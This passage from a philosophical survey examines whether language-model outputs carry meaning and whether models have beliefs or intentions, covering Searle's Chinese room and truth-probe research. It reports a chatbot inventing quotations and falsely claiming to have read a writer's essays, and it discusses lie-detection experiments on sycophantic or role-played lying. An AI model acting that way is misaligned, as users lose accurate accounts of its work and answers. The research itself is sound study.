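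Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, makes a related objection from the philosopher Emma Borg. Even if Grice is right that conventions begin with speakers' intentions, it doesn't follow that everyone who later uses a word needs such an intention, just as a custom can outlive the reasons people adopted it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model's training does not connect it to meaning. They imagine a community that writes the same texts as English speakers but means something completely different by them. A model trained on those texts would have the same parameters and outputs as ours. They conclude that models are sensitive to statistical stand-ins for meaning rather than to meaning itself. That seems correct about what happens inside the model. But the example is a more extreme version of Twin Earth, and externalists can treat it the same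 way.

### Their answers to deference and conceptual role

Mandelkern and Linzen argued that Luke, the logic student, can refer to Peano by deferring to earlier users of the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this about people but think it involves an implicit intention. On their view, Luke has formed a concept of Peano from the one sentence he read, and that concept explains how he uses the name later. If he then named a pet "Peano", he would need a second concept. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that a general intention to talk as the community does would not determine which meaning of "bat" a speaker is using, because the community uses the word for both the animal and the sports equipment. This second reply is stronger because it would hold even if models did belong to our linguistic community.

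Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible*, offer a version of externalism that doesn't require intentions. They think existing theories of meaning are too centred on human beings, and propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one vector for the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share, so there may be no dominant source. If the dominant source is a famous boxer, then on this theory a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer.

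A word has a single vector only in the first stage of processing. Grindrod explains that the networks behind current models then recalculate each word's vector from the words around it, so "bat" can have one vector in a text about cricket and another in a text about caves. The credit score is still a problem for Cappelen and Dever's principle as stated, because the principle covers only information from training, and the chatbot would get this customer's name from the conversation or the bank's records.

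Conceptual role semantics, which like inferentialism bases a word's meaning on its role in reasoning, works best for words like "and". If you accept A and accept B, you may infer "A and B", and from "A and B" you may infer either part. Perhaps a model that follows these rules means *and* by "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern:

| First input | Second input | Output |
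|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 1 in the truth table for "and" could stand for true, a high voltage or a bright lamp. It could even stand for false, and then the same table would describe "or". The pattern therefore represents the meaning of "and" only if the inputs can be true or false. That is correct, but the main argument was supposed to settle whether a model's sentences can be true or false. The reply shows that conceptual role can't give "and" its meaning if all other words are meaningless, without giving any independent reason to think that they are meaningless.

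### Pretending that an output means something

People learn things from chatbots every day, which would be strange if the outputs meant nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how people learn from them with what they call *ersatz meaning*. A reader who comes across the ants' trail can't help interpreting it, and in effect pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it. Readers do the same with a model's output, and find it useful. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, nothing determines what "bat" means in the answer. The reader takes it to mean the animal because only that reading is relevant and likely to teach them something. A reader who took it to mean sports equipment would have chosen a poor interpretation, but would not have misunderstood the answer.

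Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, had already proposed something similar, based on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. In this account, a chatbot's outputs are props. An actor can use a banana as a dagger whatever the farmer who grew it intended, and the outputs likewise don't need a speaker's intention to play their part. People can also learn about the real world through make-believe. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where Crotone is by imagining Italy as a boot.

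A photocopy of a book has meaning although the copier intends nothing, which might seem to show that meaning doesn't require a speaker's intention. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to copiers for this reason. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the photocopy has meaning, but they think it does only because the machine preserves a text whose author had intentions. A photograph of the ants' trail would mean no more than the trail does. A model writes sentences that nobody has written before, so most of its outputs have no original whose meaning they could preserve.

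Stone and Stojnić think denying meaning to outputs makes it harder to criticise them. They discuss a conversation from 2025 in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays for a literary agent. It quoted lines she had never written and assured her that it had read every word. To call this false, or a hallucination, one has to assume that the output makes a claim about her essays. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still make the same criticism less directly, by calling such an output false on its most natural interpretation. The stronger objection is that their standard would also deny meaning to some human speech.

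### A low bar for meaning

Stone and Stojnić describe the dispute as a choice between three claims that can't all be true:

- Chatbots' outputs are meaningful.
- They are meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
- Chatbots do not have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, for people as well as machines, because people often say things they did not intend to say. Someone trying to say "Cats belong to the family Felidae" might accidentally say "Rats belong to the family Felidae." That sentence is false, and a quiz judge would mark it wrong, because "rats" still means rats even though the speaker never intended to say it.

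In another of their examples, a doctor wants a patient named Mary to get her medication at six. He looks at his watch, which shows four o'clock, points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives Jane the medication at seven and can fairly claim to have followed the instructions. The doctor's words meant something different from what he intended.

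Stone and Stojnić explain slips using psychologists' models of speech production. A speaker starts with a concept, such as that of a tennis racket. The concept activates the matching entry in a mental dictionary, and the activation spreads to related entries, such as "bat". Later stages turn the most active entry into sounds. If that is the wrong entry, the speaker says "tennis bat". On their theory, the most active entry determines which word the speaker has used, and two utterances contain the same word if the entries behind them trace back to the same coining. The "racket" of tennis and the "racket" that means a noise are different words, because the first goes back through French to Arabic and the second began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound.

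They argue that training gives language models something similar. To predict the next words well, a model has to assign higher probabilities to "serve" and "fault" after one use of "racket", and to "din" and "banging" after the other. Training therefore pushes the vectors for the two uses apart. They cite experiments in which language models distinguished fine-grained senses of words. When a model writes "racket", the active pattern determines which word it is, and that word has its conventional meaning. They compare this to a chess program, whose outputs are chess moves although it doesn't intend to follow the rules. Unlike Wheeler, they don't rely on developers' intentions, because no developer decided that "those pieces" should refer to Guinzburg's essays.

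This theory also explains the first example about Sita. She was thinking of the animal, so the entry for the animal won, and her sentence was false. Her intention and the winning entry agree, so the example can't show which of them determines the meaning. In slips the two differ, and these cases suggest that the winning entry determines it.

Slips are weaker evidence about machines, because the person who says "rats" still intends to speak English and to tell the audience something, and only chooses the wrong word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could weaken their claim and say that meaning requires only this broader intention. Somebody who says "Madrid is the capital of Portugal" while asleep would be a closer comparison. Most people would probably call that a false English sentence, but they might be less sure than about the quiz case.

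Pronouns need a different treatment, since "she" is the same word whoever it refers to. Stone and Stojnić hold that linguistic rules rank the people and things under discussion, and that a pronoun refers to the highest-ranked one that fits. The ranking depends on how sentences are connected. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz poked Phil if the second half describes a result of the first, and Stanley if the two halves are parallel.

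Their evidence that these are rules, and not just clues to what the speaker intends, is a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find it odd, as if the speaker had used the wrong pronoun for Reagan. Thatcher is the only woman in the sentence, so listeners who were only working out the speaker's intention should easily take "her" to mean Thatcher. But the parallel structure seems to force "her" to refer to Reagan.

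But somebody or something still has to determine whether the sentence about Phil describes a result or a parallel. Stone and Stojnić would presumably say that, for a chatbot, the process that produced the sentence determines this. They give no evidence that a model selects such connections the way it selects word senses.

Their account of "racket" also has a gap when the context favours neither word. In speech, one entry in the mental dictionary is selected. A language model computes a single score for the token "racket", to which both patterns can contribute, and the random draw selects the token, not one of the two words. If both patterns were active, their theory does not settle which word the model wrote. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would be right that nothing determines the meaning of that output, but they would not thereby be right about outputs whose context makes the word clear.

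### Inheriting a practice or a function

Grindrod also thinks that outputs can have meaning without intentions, but starts by distinguishing theories of how a mental state, such as a memory, comes to be about something from theories of how words do. Philosophers who ask whether a model's outputs are meaningful have mostly applied theories of the first kind, and Grindrod agrees that a model trained only to predict text doesn't meet the conditions those theories set. But words can rely on a language that already exists, and a perception or a memory doesn't have to. So an output might be about Madrid even if nothing inside the model is.

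One of the two theories of linguistic meaning that Grindrod applies is Gareth Evans's proposal that every name belongs to a *naming practice*, a body of information that a community associates with the name's bearer. *Producers* deal with the bearer directly and add information, while *consumers* only take up what others have added. People who live in Madrid are producers for "Madrid", and everyone alive today is only a consumer for "Aristotle". Consumers still use the name in the full sense. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers for every name, since they have absorbed the information but can't deal with the bearers directly. This explains why models seem to depend on human speakers, while still allowing the models' words to have meaning.

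Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly because several practices can share one name. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests replacing it with Eliot Michaelson's *futurism*, the view that later events can help determine what a word referred to. If a text mentions "Madrid" and goes on to describe a small town in New Mexico, the later text could determine that the name referred to the town all along.

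Ruth Millikan explains meaning by function. People keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. The function of statements, for example, is to give hearers true beliefs, which they do by corresponding to states of affairs, much as a bee's dance corresponds to the location of nectar. A particular statement inherits this function from earlier statements, even if it fails to perform it. According to Grindrod, the function must also help to explain why the word occurs on this occasion. It doesn't for the ants, but it does for a language model, because it was trained by analysing the reasons why people use the word where they do.

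Grindrod denies that this is true of a model that looks only at the previous word, like the one in the restaurant example at the start of the report, because its analysis is too shallow. It is unclear at what point a model's analysis becomes deep enough. Stone and Stojnić require less. They would count the output of a mindless program that stitches together paraphrased passages as meaningful, because its words have the right history.

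Grindrod leaves words such as "that" as an open problem. Theories that don't rely on intentions often appeal to pointing, intonation or what is visible, and a text-only model has little or no access to these. One suggestion is that such a word can have several meanings at once, one fixed by the speaker's intention and another by publicly available facts. A model's "that" could then have only the meaning fixed by public facts.

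### Taking the conversation at face value

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the third of the three claims. They start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, and add premises they consider reasonable for any speaker. A speaker who reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and therefore believes them. Answering is also an action, and anyone who acts has intentions. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, and so has the intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require.

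They present this as an argument from evidence, which doesn't require that answering questions *consists in* having a mind. So thought experiments about mindless systems that talk like people don't worry them. Similarly, if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, it is reasonable to suspect him of murder even though an innocent explanation is possible.

Cappelen and Dever's argument starts from the observation that a chatbot has *answered* a question, which already treats its output as meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that we observe only a string that we can interpret as an answer. Cappelen and Dever defend the observation by pointing out how rarely people mistake mindless things for minds. But until recently, almost everything that could hold a long conversation was human, so that record is weak evidence of how well we judge machines. Stone and Stojnić add that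 Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention would be in a system like ChatGPT. Cappelen and Dever's argument also assumes far more than it needs to just to show that outputs can be true or false.

### One output on each view

Cappelen and Dever imagine that someone asks Claude for the capital of Spain, and Claude answers, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." The answer looks perfectly clear, although "capital" can also mean money or an upper-case letter. The table applies each view to this sentence.

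| View | Where the output gets its meaning | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Nowhere, but readers pretend that it has one | Only on the reading that a reader gives it |
| Mallory | From a game of make-believe | Not literally, but readers can learn a truth from it |
| Stone and Stojnić | From the English words that the model selected | Yes, whether or not Claude means anything by it |
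| Grindrod, following Evans | From the practices of using "Madrid" and "Spain", which the model has taken up | Yes |
| Grindrod, following Millikan | From the function for which people reproduce such sentences | Yes |
| Cappelen and Dever | From Claude's use of English to answer the question | Yes, and Claude knows it |

All of these views can explain why the user ends up with a true belief about Spain, so the usefulness of such answers doesn't favor any one of them. Stone and Stojnić's view seems the most plausible for this sentence. It explains human slips, which views that require intentions handle badly, and it doesn't depend on what is going on in Claude's mind, if Claude has one.

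### The probability of an ambiguous string

Earlier sections added up the probabilities of different wordings of one meaning, such as "USA" and "United States". Ambiguity is the reverse problem. A model gives the string "A bat is stuck in the window" one continuation probability, but the string can express two propositions with different probabilities of being true. Suppose that in some context the model means the animal, in whatever sense of "means" a theory allows, in 80% of the cases in which it writes the sentence. The numbers in this example are invented.

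| Reading | Share of outputs | Probability of truth |
|---|---|---|
| An animal is stuck | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A piece of sports equipment is stuck | 0.20 | 0.60 |

If Stone and Stojnić are right, and the model selects one of the two words each time, each output has either a 0.10 or a 0.60 probability of being true. A reader who sees only the string, and knows nothing that links the choice of word to the facts, should assign it a probability of 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.20. This is a sensible estimate for the output, but neither proposition has that probability. On Cappelen and Dever's view, the calculation is the same, with the model's intention in place of the selected word.

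Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that nothing gives an output one reading rather than the other, so there are no shares of each reading to average over. The probability that the sentence is true is 0.10 or 0.60, depending on how a reader interprets it. They advise readers to choose the interpretation likely to benefit them most, which will often be one that makes the output true. If graders accepted the sentence whenever either reading was true, its measured probability of truth would be between 0.60 and 0.70, and the model would look more accurate because of generous grading.

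One could try to estimate the shares by sampling continuations from the model. If 80 of 100 continuations mention wings or squeaking, the model was probably writing about an animal in most cases. Stone and Stojnić would treat these continuations as evidence about a choice the model had already made, whereas for a futurist they could help make the sentence about an animal. On the futurist's view, the sentence's truth conditions would depend partly on text the model has not yet written, so the probability that the sentence is true could not be fixed when the sentence ends.

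Ambiguity also affects the measurement of credence. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 when asked whether a bat is stuck in the window, and 0.90 when asked whether *no* bat is stuck there. The two add up to 1.50, which looks incoherent. But if the model interpreted the first question as being about sports equipment and the second as being about animals, both figures match the table. A test of claims and their negations must therefore ensure that both questions have the same reading. This is easier than fixing the meaning of an output, because a person asks the questions. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye would accept that the questioner's intention can determine what "bat" means, and the questioner can write "cricket bat" to remove the ambiguity.

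## Whether a model has beliefs, intentions or understanding

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument depends on the premise that language models have no intentions or related attitudes. The best-known argument for a premise of this kind dates from 1980 and concerns computer programs in general. More recently, researchers have looked for something like beliefs in the numbers inside trained models.

### The Chinese room

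Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, discusses a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A human reader can tell that he didn't eat it, although the story never says so. Schank's program could also answer such questions, using stored information about restaurants. Searle objects to the claim that such a program literally understands the story.

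Searle imagines being locked in a room with several batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but English instructions tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another the questions, and the symbols he returns the answers. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and to the people outside both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English ones. Since he does everything a computer following the same instructions would do, he concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

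Searle accepts that machines can think, because he counts brains as machines. He holds that the brain's physical and chemical processes produce understanding, whereas a program can run on almost anything, even a set of water pipes whose valves a man opens and closes by following the program's rules.

The *systems reply* is that the man is only part of a system that includes the rules and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do the calculations in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy compares the man to Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head to Dr. Jekyll. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll does if he meets certain other conditions for understanding.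 The comparison exposes a gap in Searle's answer, because what is true of a host need not be true of the process it runs. For example, a computer can simulate a second computer that opens files the first one can't. But this doesn't show that the process in the man's head understands anything.

The *robot reply* is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections to the world. Searle says this concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and some of his replies move the robot's legs, but he knows none of this and still only follows the rules. His argument is therefore broader than Bender and Koller's octopus argument, which is much weaker against a model that accepts images.

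### Original and derived intentionality

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A person's belief that it is raining is about rain whether or not anyone interprets it, so philosophers say it has *original* intentionality. A road sign or a thermostat's display has *derived* intentionality, because it is about something only through the people who made it or use it. According to Searle, we say an automatic door "knows" when to open because "in artifacts we extend our own intentionality". On his view, any intentionality a computer appears to have is in the minds of its programmers and users.

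Even if Searle is right about understanding, a model's sentences could still be true or false. Suppose a note from the room says in Chinese that the man didn't eat the hamburger. Searle says the symbols don't symbolise anything, but his example shows only that they mean nothing to the person handling them. The note could have derived intentionality, as a road sign does, which would be enough to give it truth conditions. The argument also doesn't show that the answers are unreliable. The rulebook could list a well-calibrated probability next to each answer, and Searle could copy it without knowing what it measured.

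Evidence about a model's internal states would not change Searle's mind, because he would regard those states as more uninterpreted symbols. The researchers who study them mostly assume that a state can count as a belief because of the information it carries and the effects it has. Their experiments can show whether a model has states that work like beliefs, but not that working like a belief is enough to make a state a belief, which Searle denies.

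### Looking for truth with a probe

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers that it recalculates in every layer. Information only flows forward through the text, so researchers usually look at the vector for the end of a sentence, which can contain information about the whole sentence. A *truth probe* is a classifier like the probes of Wu and colleagues, but trained to separate true sentences from false ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to train the probe on labelled statements and then apply it to new ones.

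The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each number h in the vector by a learned weight w, add a constant b, and turn the result into a value between 0 and 1:

probe output = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)).

Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, the weights are 2 and −1, and b is zero. A sentence with the vector (1.5, 0.5) gets a sum of 2.5 and an output of 0.92, while one with (−1, 0.5) gets a sum of −2.5 and an output of 0.08. The weights define a direction in the space of vectors, and researchers call it a truth direction if true sentences lie further along it than false ones.

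In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested a kind of probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had proposed, which uses a small neural network instead of a linear formula. They applied these probes to LLaMA 30b, a 2023 model from Meta, training them on statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies and testing them on a subject left out of the training. The probes classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer. But hardly any of these statements contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated scientific facts, for example by changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the probes did worse than guessing.

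| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

For the last column, the training data included the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies, but the probes still did only slightly better than chance. A probe that ignored "not" would be wrong about a negated sentence whenever it was right about the original, so it would score about 18%. The results in the middle column are between 18% and 50%, so the probes may partly have detected whether the things a sentence mentions belong together.

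Levinstein and Herrmann also tested Contrast-Consistent Search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs of a sentence and its negation. If the probe gives them p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises values that don't add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. But a probe can score almost perfectly by giving 0.99 to every sentence without a "not" and 0.01 to every sentence with one. In one layer of LLaMA 30b, the average values were 0.990 and 0.012. The probes' accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest score possible. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by normalising the vectors for the two kinds of sentence separately, and reported accuracies above 80% on many datasets. The same normalisation did not help with LLaMA.

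Better training data might fix these failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann also raise more general objections. Training with labels requires sentences whose truth nobody disputes, and the true ones among these are usually also widely believed and easy to look up. A probe that detects "true and commonly believed" would pass every test and then fail on the disputed sentences it is needed for. Requiring coherence doesn't rule out such a probe either, because the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to 1.

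An accurate probe doesn't necessarily reveal what the model believes, either. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he believes the opposite. Similarly, training rewards a probe for accurate predictions even if the model uses the information differently.

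### Four standards for a belief

In response to these problems, Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four standards for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right about settled questions that the model should be able to answer.
- *Coherence*: it respects logic and rewording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same value, and the method of reading the state should also work for sentences joined by "and".
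- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- *Use*: the model relies on it when producing its output.

Researchers test whether a model uses an internal state by editing the state and seeing what changes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If someone edits its vectors so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" moves from true to false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that it was using the state. The test is harder for beliefs than for grammar. Changing a noun from plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are", but the effect of a changed belief depends on what else the model is doing, since a model needs accurate beliefs when it is trying to deceive somebody as well as when it is trying to help.

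Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. If a model represented truth differently in every subject, one could still say it had beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't identify them in a new subject, where doing so would be most useful. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets all four standards, and think attributing beliefs to models would be much less helpful if none did.

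### Newer results on truth directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested uniformity on a much larger scale, mainly with the chat model Llama-3.3-70B. They used about 1,200 statements of each of four kinds: true or false by definition, by logic, as matters of fact, or within a work of fiction. A fifth kind consisted of 4,000 descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour, with the ethical ones counted as true. Linear probes trained on any one kind had a ROC-AUC above 95 on that kind and also worked well on the other four.

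On two kinds of lying, probes trained on the other kinds of statement scored only about 55, little better than chance. For the first, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a certain answer. They counted the model as lying if it switched to the user's answer and as honest if it kept its original one. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Since the user then expects falsehoods, they counted true statements as lies.

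A probe trained on everything together did well on all of them, and Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has a general truth direction that narrower training misses. But this direction can't represent only truth, because it has to group "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" with real facts and, in the test with the dishonest character, classify false statements as honest. It may represent something closer to whether a statement is appropriate in its context. In the flattery test, a claim by someone with a doctorate in mathematics that the answer is A is some evidence for A, so the model's switch to A may be a change of opinion and not a lie.

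Ying and colleagues also found that pushing the model's internal states along the general direction made performance slightly worse, while pushing them along directions that work for only one kind of statement made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. The researchers suggest that the model may encode general truthfulness without relying on it to produce true outputs.

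Post-training seems to separate flattery further from other falsehoods. Probes trained on definitional, logical, factual and fictional statements scored 74 on the flattery test in the pretrained versions of two Llama models, but 62 in the chat version of the larger model and 59 in that of the smaller one.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model only has to recall a fact, and become unreliable when judging a statement requires working out and storing intermediate results. Probes on early layers seem to detect superficial features of the sentence. Telling the model to assess correctness changes the direction and can make the probe work better on new factual questions. Together, these studies provide good evidence of accuracy on simple facts and mixed evidence of uniformity, but none identifies a single state that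 clearly meets all four standards.

### Do models hallucinate because they lack propositions?

*Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues that nothing a language model represents can be true or false, because models represent meaning at the level of tokens and only propositions have truth values. The paper separates this *truth representation problem* from the *truth source problem*, which is that the training data contain falsehoods. Removing the falsehoods would not solve the representation problem, since a model trained only on true sentences could still recombine their words into a false one.

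The paper defines a proposition as a discrete unit that has a truth value or a probability of truth, can be found and changed independently of other units, and is linked to a checkable state of affairs. Its best evidence concerns independence. In an experiment by other researchers, correcting a model's false belief that the capital of Namibia is Namibia also made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. As a remedy, the paper proposes giving each basic proposition its own vector, but presents this as a research programme, not a tested design.

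The truth probes count against the claim that models don't represent truth at all, since a probe could not separate new true statements from false ones if the vectors carried no relevant information. *Language Without Propositions* accepts that studies have found directions associated with factuality, and even that models represent basic propositions, though spread over a vast number of vectors. Its remaining claim is that these representations are not separate enough.

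However, a system can represent a proposition without having a separate unit for it. A map of France represents Lyon as south of Paris, but no part of the map is reserved for that fact, and moving Lyon would change much else that the map represents. Complete independence would be a defect for most propositions, because a system that could change "John has at least two cats" to true and leave "John has at least one cat" false would be incoherent. The paper therefore requires independence only for basic propositions, but it admits that Wittgenstein, who inspired the idea, gave up looking for them.

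The paper also uses Donald Davidson's principle of charity, that we can attribute beliefs to a speaker only if we can interpret most of what the speaker says as true. It argues that language models hallucinate too pervasively for us to attribute beliefs to them. That is hard to reconcile with how often current models answer factual questions correctly or write proofs that are correct when checked line by line. A model can also give a false output without lacking the relevant representation. If Ying and colleagues are right about flattery, a chat model can represent an answer as dishonest and still give it.

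### Beliefs, desires and intentions

In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They first check whether models have internal states that represent the world, using five conditions from existing philosophical theories:

| Condition | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The states carry information about the world | Probes can read the positions on a game board from a model's vectors |
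| They affect what the system does | Editing the represented board changes the predicted moves |
| They take part in ordinary patterns of reasoning | A model combines separately stored facts to answer a question |
| Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent | Relations among colour terms resemble relations among perceived colours |
| A selection process produced them | Training keeps the settings that reduce errors |

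Researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from Othello, a game played on 64 squares, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A probe of the model's vectors then identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The probe itself might have computed this from the list of moves, so the researchers also edited the vectors as if a disc had changed colour, and the model's predictions changed to fit the new board. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have robust internal representations. They also mention less favourable evidence, including a suggestion that the Othello model predicts moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones.

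Beliefs and desires also require dispositions to act. On *interpretationist* theories, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. *Representationalist* theories also require internal states that play the right part in producing that behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think that programs which plan, write and test software over many steps are striking evidence of beliefs and desires on either theory. It is natural to explain what these programs do by what they take the code to contain and what they are trying to achieve.

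Goldstein and Levinstein see several complications in attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to language models. Users set the models' goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and a model's behaviour may come from competing influences instead of one consistent set of desires. The first two objections seem weak, since employees pursue goals that others set for them and people with severe amnesia still have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat, because a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. One possible answer is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people to achieve it. They conclude that models have representations, but leave open whether models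 have beliefs, desires and intentions.

This leaves Hattiangadi and Schoubye's premise unproven. On their account, an implicit intention is enough, such as Sita's when her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat". Goldstein and Levinstein cite work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, in which features for a rhyming word became active before the model wrote the line leading up to it. The same features represented a concept in English, French and Chinese. A state that represents a concept and causes the model to write the word looks much like an implicit intention to use the word in that sense. It is still much less than an intention in Grice's sense, because choosing a word in advance need not involve an audience.

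### Representing a sentence as false and still finding it likely

A model trained to predict text needs to estimate what the writer will say as well as what is true. Suppose it represents the claim that carrots greatly improve night vision as probably false, and has to predict how different writers will answer the question "Do carrots greatly improve night vision?" If every writer answers according to their own belief, the correct probabilities are as follows, using invented numbers.

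| Who answers | Share who believe the myth | Probability of "yes" | Internal probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of an online forum | 70% | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Authors of medical textbooks | 2% | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The model is right to predict "yes" for the forum, because most members would say that. Its representation of the truth can still help it predict what well-informed writers will say. Levinstein and Herrmann make the same point about an investor who cares only about making a profit but needs accurate beliefs about companies to do so.

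Some evidence suggests that such gaps exist. Burns and colleagues found that their probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, though the failures on LLaMA make it doubtful that those probes always detected truth. Ravfogel and colleagues provide a clearer case, a small model that had memorised true answers but gave them less probability after a false statement.

To show that a model represents truth separately from likelihood, a researcher needs a probe that detects truth and not just likelihood. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to separate likely from unlikely tokens in non-factual text, then tested them on true and false statements. It compared probes on ordinary internal states with probes on "centroids", quantities extracted from one component of the same layer. The centroid probes transferred better from likelihood to truth,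 and the paper takes this as a sign that they capture how the model outputs true statements. But if the true statements in the test were also the more likely ones, a probe could do well by detecting only likelihood.

If there is a gap between what a model represents internally and its continuation probabilities, a probe's output could replace those probabilities as the proxy, much as Lepori and colleagues used internal states to judge whether events were possible. But training a probe usually requires labelled truths, and the probe may learn what people commonly believe instead. The gap would also complicate defining credence by the probabilities of "yes" and "no". On the forum, that definition gives the model a credence of 0.70 in a claim that it represents as 95% likely to be false. A representationalist could say that the internal state is the belief and that the answer imitates the forum's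 members, provided that the model uses the state in the right way.

The gap should be smaller in contexts where writers know the facts and have reason to report them, as in the second row of the table. This may be why Srey and colleagues separated true statements from false ones more accurately when they compared factual with non-factual introductions.
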